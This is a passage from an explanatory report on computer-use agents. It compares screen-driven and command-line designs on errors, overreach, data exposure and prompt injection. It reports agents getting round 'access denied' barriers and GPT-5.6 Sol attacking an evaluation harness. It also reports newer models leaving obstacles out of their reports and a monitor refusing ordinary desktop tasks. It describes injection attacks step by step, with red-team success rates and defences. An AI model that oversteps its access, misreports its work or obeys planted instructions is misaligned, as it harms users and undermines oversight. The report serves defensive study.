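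At least some models do avoid the graphical interface, but this doesn't mean they can't use it. In the 440-task comparison, agents could work only through the interface, and GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks, more than any agent with the original skills. The Artificial Analysis agents and *Qwen-CUA* also did well from screenshots alone. An agent that writes a script when it could click is often choosing the faster method, as a person with the same skills might.

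The sceptics have a good point that a benchmark that checks only the final result doesn't show whether the agent clicked or ran commands. The Qwen-UI-Agent used the shell in nearly all its OSWorld-Verified tasks, so its score on that benchmark is no evidence of how well it clicks. The same goes for GPT-6 Astra's 72.6%, unless OpenAI publishes how the model divided its work between clicks and commands. For someone who needs an agent to operate an old accounting program that only has windows, the only relevant results are from screen-only runs.

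The clicking and typing in short tasks in common applications can now fairly be called "largely solved", but the work people would like to hand over cannot. Opus 4.8 passed more than four in five of the short tasks in June but completed only one in five of the long ones. Most of the failures that *OSWORLD 2.0* describes have little to do with using the mouse. Agents forgot a requirement from the instructions, missed a message that arrived while they were busy, or guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

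Agents can make mistakes whether they edit a file directly or rely more on the visible interface. In one task, the agent had to record approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues kept changing the rules by chat. GPT-5.5 edited the file's contents directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 stayed closer to the visible interface and kept the workbook intact, but it missed one of the approvals.

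## Mistakes, overreach and exposed private data

GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row in that workbook without anyone attacking it. Its task was reasonable, and it had permission to edit the file. An agent can do this kind of harm on any computer, and how serious the harm is depends a good deal on what else the agent can access while it works.

### What a logged-in session gives the agent

The bookkeeper's job needs the accounting program, a spreadsheet and one folder of invoices. But the agent probably runs in the bookkeeper's own session, where the browser is logged in to the bank and a payroll folder sits next to the invoices. There may also be an SSH key, a small file that gives access to the company's server without a password. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for rights like these, which the agent has only because it runs in the user's session, whether or not the task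 needs them.

*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the access available on a machine goes unused during OSWorld tasks. The machine had over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system. Agents and people doing the same tasks both used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files.

The number of files is a poor measure of the danger. Most of those 100,000 are probably parts of programs, and one saved key can matter more than all of them. A real office computer could have fewer files that the agent doesn't need but much more sensitive ones, such as payroll records, which a test machine lacks. Still, the measurement suggests that an agent could do these tasks with far fewer rights than it gets.

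The two designs give an agent access it doesn't need in different ways. An agent in a direct loop can open the bank's website and be logged in without the password, because the browser sends the stored login automatically. On a Mac, the Accessibility permission that lets the agent click in the accounting program also lets it click in the browser. An agent with a shell can't use the bank login so easily, but it can read the payroll files and use the SSH key without opening a window that the bookkeeper might notice.

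A terminal agent normally runs under the same user account as the program that starts it, so delegating a task also passes on access that the task doesn't need. An outer program that delegates the invoice job, for example, also gives the agent access to the payroll folder, unless someone has set up a more restricted account or a sandbox.

### How far one mistake spreads

The usual case against the command line is that a single line can destroy thousands of files. Suppose a script should empty a folder of old exports, whose location it keeps in a variable:

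```
rm -rf "$OLD_EXPORTS"/*
```

If the script never set the variable, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command deletes everything on the computer that the account is allowed to delete. It doesn't ask for confirmation or move the files to the bin, where a file manager could restore them. An agent deleting old exports with a mouse would have to take extra steps to do that much damage.

The two methods are closer when it comes to more ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent that renames the 200 invoices by hand has a 1% chance of getting each name wrong, and an agent that writes a script has a 1% chance of getting the pattern wrong, which would make every name wrong.

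| | By mouse and keyboard | By script |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong names | 200 × 0.01 = 2 | 0.01 × 200 = 2 |
| Chance of at least one wrong name | 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are wrong | practically none | 1% |

The average number of mistakes is the same, but they are distributed differently. The script usually makes none and occasionally ruins the whole folder, which the bookkeeper would see at a glance. The clicking agent usually leaves a couple of bad names among 198 good ones, and nobody may notice them until an auditor asks for one of those invoices. Real agents won't have equal error rates, and a script can also fail on just a few odd file names. Still, a command's ability to change everything at once is partly an advantage, because a uniform mistake is easier to find and often easier to reverse.

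Whether anyone can reverse the mistake usually matters more than how the agent made it.

| Mistake | What it affects | How to get back |
|---|---|---|
| A script adds the wrong year | 200 file names | A second script removes it |
| `rm` deletes the wrong folder | Everything in the folder | A backup, if there is one |
| The agent drags the wrong folder to the bin | Everything in the folder | Drag it out again |
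| The agent clicks "Approve" on the wrong payment | One payment | The bank or the recipient has to cooperate |
| The agent clicks "Anyone with the link" on the payroll sheet | Everybody's salary | The user can close the link but can't recall copies |

A single mouse action can make a large change, since dragging one folder to the bin can move thousands of files. A mistaken payment or a wrongly shared link is worse than most mistakes an agent could make with a rename command, because its effects extend beyond the computer. Restoring the computer to an earlier state brings back a deleted folder but does not reverse a payment.

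Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a click, which means little in itself but is high-risk if it confirms something destructive, and a command, which usually has more direct power over files, networks and processes and is often easier to audit. Commands can also send money if the bank accepts requests from other programs. But many payment pages and office systems can only be used through a screen, so the dangerous action there will be a click. The claim that commands are riskier is strong for files on the local disk but weak for money, messages and sharing.

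### Harmless requests that end in harm

In April 2026, Ding and colleagues published a test that gives agents 300 tasks in which the user asks for nothing wrong. Two experts wrote the tasks by hand. In 159 of them, the danger is in the surroundings, such as a fake login page. The other 141 look normal, but carrying them out does harm. For example, a user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document contains confidential login details.

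Even some of the 141 tasks involve an attacker, since 45 concern malicious software or tampered code. The tasks on leaked data and system damage are closest to the accidents a bookkeeper might worry about.

The agents worked from screenshots and attempted each task three times. Ding and colleagues counted a task as harmful if any attempt had a harmful result. They judged by outcome, so opening a fake login page without entering anything did not count as harm. For all but the pop-up tasks, GPT-4o compared the agent's actions with a written description of the harm. Its verdicts agreed closely with human experts' verdicts on the two systems checked.

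| Agent | All 300 tasks | The 141 | Leaked data (25) | System damage (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.0% | 40.4% | 44.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.0% | 62.4% | 92.0% | 42.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model | 95.0% | 90.1% | 96.0% | 78.6% |
| CoAct-1, with GPT-5 directing Sonnet 4.5 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 100.0% | 85.7% |

Counting the worst of three attempts makes these figures higher than the risk on a single run. Opus 4.5 did harm at least once on 144 tasks and all three times on 89. The other 55 tasks went wrong once or twice, so the number of harmful runs out of 900 lies between

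```
89 × 3 + 55 × 1 = 322   (36%)
89 × 3 + 55 × 2 = 377   (42%)
```

That is lower than 48% but still very high for the safest model in the study. The tasks are designed to trap agents, though, so the figures don't measure how often an agent does harm in normal office work.

### Why safety training missed it

When Ding and colleagues rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests, the agents did far less harm. The Claude models had learned to refuse malicious requests, but the original requests weren't malicious. When Claude refused, it nearly always did so at its first step, and refusals after the fifth step were extremely rare. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model mostly checks for safety when it first receives the task, then carries it out. In the forwarding task, the login details may not appear until the agent opens the document, several steps after that check.

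The records of individual runs fit this account. When asked to set up a software project, both Claude models read its instructions and ran its set-up scripts without looking inside the scripts. In other runs, Opus 4.5 saw the problem but continued anyway. It read an abusive message word for word and then forwarded it, apparently treating delivering abuse as different from writing it. It also recognised a gambling site and then wrote a strategy guide for it.

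Adding an instruction to look out for harm helped only partly. On 50 tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed in all three attempts, the instruction cut the harm rate from 100% to 50% for Opus and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet. A separate monitor called MirrorGuard cut a small open model's harm rate from 100% to 24% on the same tasks, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks.

CoAct-1 did worse than Sonnet alone because it splits up the work. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused on its own but never refused inside CoAct-1. Sonnet did harm on 12 of them when given the user's original words again, and on 34 when given the full list of subtasks that CoAct-1 had written for the same job. When they asked Sonnet to work out the user's purpose from the subtasks and used its answer as the instruction, it did harm on 37. Picking tasks with such a clear contrast exaggerates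 the gap, but the counts of 12 and 34 come from the same tasks with only the wording changed.

On 80 tasks, the directing model refused five when it had to hand out work two steps at a time, and 15 when it handed over everything at once. Bigger subtasks left more of the purpose visible, and writing out the whole plan ("log in to the bank and transfer the money") seems to make a risk easier to recognise than writing an instruction to type a username.

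This matters for delegation, although the study has no results for the command line because Ding and colleagues switched off CoAct-1's script-writing agent. That agent receives no screenshots, so it couldn't have seen most of the threats. A terminal agent told to "upload payroll.xlsx to this address" would plausibly have the same trouble as Sonnet, since the subtask doesn't show who will read the file. Including the user's goal in the contract should help, but that needs testing.

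### Newer models on OpenAI's safety benchmark

The Claude models in that study are about a year old. OpenAI reported results for newer ones in September, from an internal computer-use benchmark. The figures are how often each model caused an unintended outcome when it had no automatic review and no rules about asking the user first. Automatic review further lowers the rates for OpenAI's own models.

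| Model | Unintended outcomes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% |

OpenAI chose the tasks to bring out bad behaviour. They cover what it calls the hardest business scenarios, such as exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely or deleting data. Fable 5.1's rate of 9.5% therefore doesn't measure how often it causes trouble in ordinary office work.

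A competitor, OpenAI, also ran the test on the Claude models. It used a plain harness based on both companies' own computer-use tools, but acknowledges that the tools and built-in safeguards still differed. OpenAI had also tested Astra on this benchmark during training, so it could have chosen a version that scored well, an opportunity Anthropic didn't have. The drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be the most trustworthy comparison in the table, because OpenAI had no stake in which of them did better.

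OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks down the results of a similar set of tests by type of harm. The tests cover email, messaging, web, project-management and sales applications. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The models again had no rules about when to ask the user.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
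|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Getting around restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Sol's rate for transactions is twice its overall rate, so each row must cover only the tasks that could go wrong in that way. The overall rates differ from those in the benchmark, possibly because OpenAI uses a simpler setup when it compares models from different companies.

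In this set of screen and browser tasks, the agents' mistakes were mostly buying things, leaking information and sending messages without permission, which a user can't undo. The agents rarely destroyed anything. This breakdown supports the view that limiting an agent to clicking doesn't make it safer.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving agents, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent renaming a bookkeeper's files might report that it had finished without mentioning that 12 of them were locked. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder over time, and so takes the similar scores as a sign of losing ground. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2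 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, an unchanged score could hide worse behaviour in actual use.

### When the agent goes past an obstacle

An agent can also overreach without first making a mistake, by using access that nobody meant it to use to get past an obstacle. OpenAI tested this by starting agents just after they had run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, in a simulated workplace. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and the usual safeguards were off. But ambient authority makes this behavior dangerous, because a session with many logins and keys that the task doesn't need gives the agent many ways around a barrier.

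OpenAI has also looked for overreach in ordinary command-line work by running its models on tasks that its staff had given to Codex. A grader flagged bad behaviour by severity. On 50,319 matching tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received 66 flags at severity 3 or above, about one in 760 tasks. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, received 42, or about one in 1,200. Less serious flags were much more common, at 19.7% and 14.8% of tasks. In a separate comparison, Astra had about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's overreach included using privileged access without clear approval and giving an automated job wider permissions than it needed. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish and to reading instructions too permissively.

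GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.13% in Codex and 22.0% on the computer-use benchmark are not directly comparable, because the benchmark consists of traps and the Codex tasks are everyday engineering. The two figures therefore don't show that the command line is over a hundred times safer. A fair comparison would need the same tasks and the same definition of harm for both designs. *GUI vs. CLI* made this kind of matched comparison for success rates.

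One test in the system card follows a real event that OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, after the site where developers share AI models. The incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into practice systems to find a hidden "flag". It exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI controlled its training and evaluation runs. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

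For the test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag in the harness around the exercise, where the agent was not supposed to look. With safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the harness in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI cautions that two planted targets in a hacking exercise are limited evidence about other work. Sol's behavior is worrying for command-line agents in general because it treated the harness as something it could use.

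The same problem develops more slowly in long-running agents. In late September OpenAI launched *dots*, agents that stay on permanently and take one job after another. In its tests, the limits on what an agent could do often changed between jobs without the user mentioning it, and the agent had to infer them from records and context. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five related jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe. When something changed in the middle of a job, the agents passed 45 of 49 tests, including all 17 in which the permissions changed explicitly. Agents seem to respect a limit well when someone states it, so users would do well to repeat the limits when they start a new job.

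### What leaves the computer

Even an agent that makes no mistakes sends private data to the company that runs its model. In a direct loop, the harness sends a picture of everything in the captured area. If that area is the whole desktop, the bookkeeper's model provider also receives the email in the next window and any notification that appears, including the words of people who never agreed to share them. Capturing only the accounting program's window would avoid most of this exposure.

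The harness usually resends a screenshot with each later request until it drops the image from the conversation. Dropping it doesn't delete the copies the provider has already received.

When an agent runs a command, the model receives only what the command prints, which can be very little. The query for the November figures returned two columns, account and amount. A script could add up the amounts on the computer and print just the total, so the individual entries would never reach the model. A screenshot of the same report would expose more.

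An agent that doesn't know a system has to look around first. To learn what a table's columns mean, it might print the whole table, including customers' bank details. It might also open a settings file, which may contain in readable form a password that would usually appear on screen as a row of dots. The command `env`, which programmers use to check how a session is set up, often prints access keys in plain text. Limiting the length of the output doesn't prevent this, because a key could be in the first few lines.

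The accessibility tree has some of both weaknesses. It leaves out pictures, but it can include text that the user has scrolled out of sight. If the outer program delegates to a terminal agent that uses a different company's model, two providers receive parts of the same job.

Running the agent on a remote desktop protects the office computer from accidents, but Huang and colleagues point out that the user then has to move data and applications into an environment the provider controls. OpenAI's hosted shell has the same drawback.

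How long the provider keeps the material depends on the product and the contract. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention to eligible API customers it has approved, on the parts of the API that support it. A firm that builds its own agent can apply, but a bookkeeper who uses Astra through a personal ChatGPT subscription can't rely on that arrangement, because the subscription doesn't make them an API customer.

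Privacy also conflicts with supervision. OpenAI automatically checks the reasoning and actions of every Astra agent that uses tools, which requires access to what the agent is doing. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which should let it strengthen this monitoring while protecting customers' data.

Zero Data Retention covers only the provider's copies. The harness may keep its own log, and to let people review each click, a developer has to save the screenshots that go with it. Even with the strictest agreement with OpenAI, a firm could still have hundreds of screenshots of its payroll on its own server.

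## Hidden instructions in what the agent reads

The bookkeeper's 200 invoices come from other companies, as does much of what appears on an office screen. Whoever wrote that material can try to influence an agent that reads it. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or images where the agent will read them, to make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need a password or direct access to the bookkeeper's computer.

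### From a planted paragraph to an action

Suppose an attacker emails the firm an invoice containing a paragraph meant for AI agents, which asks for a copy of the payroll file. The attack could go like this:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to enter the amounts from this week's invoices in a spreadsheet.
2. The agent opens the invoice, and the harness adds its contents to the conversation history, either as a screenshot or as text.
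3. The model reads the history and proposes its next action. If the attack works, the action is to open the payroll folder.
4. The harness carries out the request, which looks like any other. The bookkeeper's account has the right to open that folder, so the agent has it too.
5. The agent sends the file from the bookkeeper's email account, returns to the invoices and finishes the job.

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) traces the problem to the model's input, a single sequence of tokens in which nothing firmly separates the developer's instructions from the text of an invoice. Providers label user messages and tool results, but the labels are also tokens, and the model has learned to follow them only most of the time. In Chen and colleagues' policy formula, an injection is a part of the observation o_t that the model treats as part of the user's goal g. It also stays in the history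 h_t, so it can take effect many steps later.

An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as a dialog's prompt to choose a folder before exporting or the expense rules in a company document. It therefore can't guard against hidden instructions by ignoring every instruction, and has to judge which ones serve the user's task.

An attack can also fail partway. *AgentHijack* (2026), which tested doctored images on web pages in 600 online cases, measures success at three points: whether the model produces the text the attacker wanted, whether that text becomes an action, and whether the action has the intended effect on the computer. If the model repeats a planted command in its written answer but never runs it, the attack succeeds only at the first point and does no damage. Success rates measured at that point will therefore be higher than rates that count stolen files.

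### What each design lets in

| Way in | Design it mainly affects | Could a person at the screen notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a page or in an email | Both | Usually, unless it is tiny or hidden |
| Altered pixels in an image | Direct loop | They would see the picture but probably not the change |
| Pop-up or notification | Direct loop | Yes, if they are watching |
| Hidden text in a document | Command line | No |
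| File names, error messages and other output | Command line | Only in the log |
| Package documentation or a settings file | Command line | Only by opening the file |
| Third-party skill or tool description | Command line | Only by reading it, and it may change later |
| A terminal agent's report | Delegation | Only by reading the report closely |

In a direct loop, anything in the captured part of the screen can carry an attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks that used pop-ups, altered images, the fine print on a page and posts on trusted sites such as Reddit. Notifications are a particular problem because they appear without the agent choosing to open them. Anyone who can send the bookkeeper a chat message may be able to put a sentence in the agent's next screenshot.

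Attacks through images have been less effective than attacks through text. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) found that existing image attacks were much less effective against models that an attacker can reach only through an API. The paper's new method did get such models to produce the exact harmful output the attacker wanted. Some text attacks that had failed on their own also worked when an image was added, which is a concern for agents that receive both a screenshot and the text of the accessibility tree.

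A browser agent can carry data from one website to another. Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which keeps a website from reading another site's data. An agent gets around it as a person does, by opening both sites. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browser agents. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read data from another site, which for the bookkeeper might be the bank.

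An agent with a shell is less exposed to what is on the screen, but it reads more of what is inside files. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for worked answers. In one version, the PDF's text also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. An agent working from a screenshot would not have seen it. The hidden request was harmless and Howard tried only two assistants, so the test shows that an assistant can act on hidden text, but not how often a damaging request would work.

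The bookkeeper's renaming script never opens the invoices, so text inside them can't reach the model. But the senders chose the file names, and the agent reads those when it lists the folder.

A downloaded package comes with documentation that the agent may read and set-up scripts that it may run. Once a malicious script is running, it can work without influencing the model, but the documentation can persuade the agent to run it. Little persuasion may be needed, since the Claude models in Ding and colleagues' tests ran such scripts without reading them.

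Third-party skills are worse in one respect, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions and the author doesn't have to disguise orders as data. Tools that agents connect to over a network have the same weakness, and they can change after the user approves them. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. A tool that offered a random fact of the day later gave the agent a new description, with instructions to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number. The attacker could obtain the whole message history even though the user's WhatsApp tool was genuine and already approved. An expert's review of a skill or tool therefore applies only to the version the expert read.

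Attackers have also started to plant settings files that an agent loads at the start of every session, so that one successful attack continues to affect later sessions. SmarterArticles cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of injections hidden in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. These detections can include false alarms and security tests, and the figures don't show how many attacks worked.

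### When the terminal agent's report carries the attack

When one agent delegates work to another, planted text can appear to come from a trusted source. For example, a terminal agent might read an invoice containing planted text and report to the outer agent, which delegated the task, that a supplier's bank details have changed and need updating. The outer agent never sees the invoice and has reason to trust the report. It may also have the bank's website open, which the terminal agent did not, so the attack can gain access that the terminal agent never had.

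The independent auditor in LongHorizon-Harness would help if it checked the claim against a source the attacker didn't write. If it only opened the invoice, it would find the new bank details there and confirm them. OpenAI seems to regard messages between agents as a distinct problem, since its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a separate test for unintended engagement with messages from outside agents.

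Delegation can also keep an attack from spreading. If the outer program accepts only a count and an exit code from the renaming job, a planted paragraph cannot reach it. The risk comes from free-text reports, which are also the most useful when something unexpected happens.

### The tests on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down attack success rates by the kind of work, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. The rates are out of date because the model is now several generations old, but people still cite them as evidence that screen agents are far easier to attack than command-line agents.

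For the coding and screen tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade revises its injections based on what has worked, and it had up to 200 attempts at each goal. The browser test used Anthropic's own attacker, which had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Extended thinking is a setting that lets the model reason for longer before it acts.

| Test | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
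|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Coding, extended thinking | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Screen, extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Screen, extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser, standard thinking | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

For several attempts, the figure is the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The first two tests differed in more than their environment, although VentureBeat described them as the same attack moved from a coding environment to a graphical one. Anthropic and Gray Swan brought in a stronger attacker for the screen test because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 0% on the older version with extended thinking. Anthropic describes no such change to the coding test. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% on the screen test with extended thinking, and 7.1% within 200 attempts without it.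 Opus 4.6 thus scored either 0% or 78.6% through the same kind of interface, depending on the attacker.

The tasks and the attacker's goals also differed. In the screen test, the agent could always find the injection and the scenarios were simplified, so Anthropic expects lower rates in actual use. The browser test is another reason for caution, because agents there also saw planted content through screenshots, at least some of the time, and the attacker rarely succeeded. Isolating the effect of the interface would require testing one attacker, with the same goals and number of attempts, against the same tasks by screen and by command line.

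The samples also look small. Every 200-attempt rate in the stronger screen test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so there were probably 14 goals. If so, 78.6% is 11 goals, and the safeguards prevented three of them. The coding test's rates are all multiples of one fortieth, which suggests 40 goals. Zero out of 40 is a good result, but a model vulnerable on 7% of possible goals would still produce it about one time in 20.

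### Why repeated attempts matter

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

```
P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 87% of the time. Real attacks match this formula at first, but succeed less often than it predicts as the number of attempts grows. The news site The Decoder reported Gray Swan results for Claude Opus 4.5 after one, ten and 100 attempts, which can be compared with the screen test of Opus 4.6.

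| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some goals are harder for an attacker to achieve than others. Attacks may succeed quickly for some goals and keep failing for others, however often the attacker tries. An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, since its later attempts should be better than its first. Either way, a low success rate for one attempt does little to show that an agent is safe from a determined attacker.

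Outside a laboratory, an attacker can spread attempts across many targets. If an attacker sends the same invoice to 200 firms and 1% of the attempts succeed, two firms would lose data on average. Anthropic similarly points out that one text planted on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it. Attackers usually can't see why an attempt on a stranger's computer failed, but they can buy access to the same agent and practise on it.

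Scoring changes also affect these figures. In its system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 16.5% success rate within 100 attempts on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, compared with the 63% The Decoder had reported. By then, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some of the grading. Anthropic had also stopped reporting attacks in which the user is the attacker, which may account for part of the difference.

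### Figures for newer models

Attacks on published tests now succeed much less often than they did then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 5. On a general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its system card.

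Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is strong evidence that the tested attacks no longer work, but weaker evidence about new ones. Even for the same kind of attack, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 independent scenarios about one time in 20. The word "solved" also seems at odds with OpenAI's admission in December 2025, mentioned by The Decoder, that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

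The coding rate was above zero for later models. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that went through Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Both models are newer than Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6's perfect score reflects the attacker of the time as well as the model.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports October robustness scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol of 99.99% against direct injections, in which the conflicting instruction comes from the user's side, and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside material such as a web page. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Cross also mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

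Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has apparently resisted attacks well in most tests, but some succeeded in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. This benchmark consists of long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, in which attackers try to steal data or install ransomware. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. As an AI security company, PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tests check whether an attack actually affected the system.

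None of these rates is for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the tests' attackers and scoring differ too much to rank Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's current models by how hard they are to hijack.

### Training the model to keep to the user's task

One defence is to train a model on many examples of planted instructions and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Developers also teach models to rank the developer's and user's instructions above any in a file or on a web page, an ordering often called an instruction hierarchy.

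The rates Anthropic measured without extra safeguards, all with extended thinking, give some idea of how much the models themselves improved.

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts | Browser, 10 attempts | Screen, stronger attacker, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 54.2% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.0% | 18.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 78.6% |

The Opus models' resistance can't be credited entirely to training against injections, because these models are also more capable in general. When operating a screen, Opus 4.6 resisted single attempts better than Opus 4.5 (17.8% succeeded, compared with 28.0%), but a persistent attacker reached just as many goals.

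More reasoning doesn't reliably protect an agent from hidden instructions. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 14.8% of the time without it. Anthropic didn't see this pattern in its other injection tests, and it couldn't examine the benchmark runs because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret.

Training adds no delay when the agent runs, but it could make the agent too suspicious. If the bookkeeper asks it to follow the steps in a supplier's email, a model that has learned to distrust instructions in outside material may refuse or skip a step.

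The ranking of sources is harder to apply when an agent works from screenshots. When a command prints a file, the harness can label the text with the file it came from. A single screenshot can contain the user's notes, a genuine system warning and a stranger's advertisement, and the model has to work out who wrote each one from its appearance, even though attackers can copy the appearance of a system warning.

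### Scanning content for injections

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate models that sort what the agent reads into "probably an injection" and "probably not". When a classifier flags a probable injection, the main model receives a warning and takes it into account. The classifiers are on by default in many of Anthropic's agent products.

In the screen test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards, mainly these classifiers, cut the success rate of a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%. They helped less against 200 attempts, presumably because the attacker can try many wordings to find one that gets past both models. They helped weaker models more. In the coding test, for example, they cut the 200-attempt success rate against Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 25%.

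The main drawback of safeguards is false alarms. Anthropic's updated safeguards raised 15 times fewer in ordinary traffic than the previous version and were also faster. But they seem to have let slightly more attacks through, with about three of the 389 browser scenarios successfully attacked instead of one. Those numbers are too small to be sure of the increase, but most users would probably accept the trade, since they will meet far more harmless pages than attacks.

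A scanner has more chances to be wrong in a direct loop because the loop produces so many observations. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% per item, the chance of at least one false alarm over a task with 50 screenshots is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the agent does the same job with eight commands, the chance is about 0.8%.

The scanner also has to find the attack in an image, and it can't rely on looking for things that seem out of place. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed realistic injections in the parts of phone screens that other users can fill, such as posts and comments. It tested five models in ten apps with 11 attacker goals, and all five were vulnerable. How realistic an injection looked didn't predict whether it worked. *MIRAGE* concludes that a defence has to consider the action requested in the content, where the agent is about to act or which parts of the screen outsiders can write to. The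 models were fairly small or old, including GPT-4o mini, and the test measured only the agent's immediate response, so it doesn't show how much harm would have followed.

On a command line, the harness can attach a warning where it is relevant. Anthropic adds a reminder to each file that Claude Code reads, telling the model to consider whether the file is malicious. A harness could add a similar reminder to every screenshot, but a warning repeated 50 times in one task probably carries less information each time.

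Foerster and colleagues regard defences that recognise attacks as fragile, because they can miss new kinds of attack, and a model that reviews an agent's actions can itself be manipulated by planted text.

### Fixing the plan before the agent looks

Foerster and colleagues avoid recognition altogether for one class of attack. They use two models, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program for the task before anyone has looked at the screen. A perception model looks at the screen later and answers the questions in that program, but it can't change the program. For the bookkeeper's export, a simplified plan might be:

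```
screen = look("describe the accounting window")
if not check(screen, "is the November report open?"):
    click(find("Reports menu"))
    click(find("November report"))
    screen = look("describe the accounting window")
if check(screen, "is a warning visible?"):
    stop and tell the user
click(find("Export button"))
```

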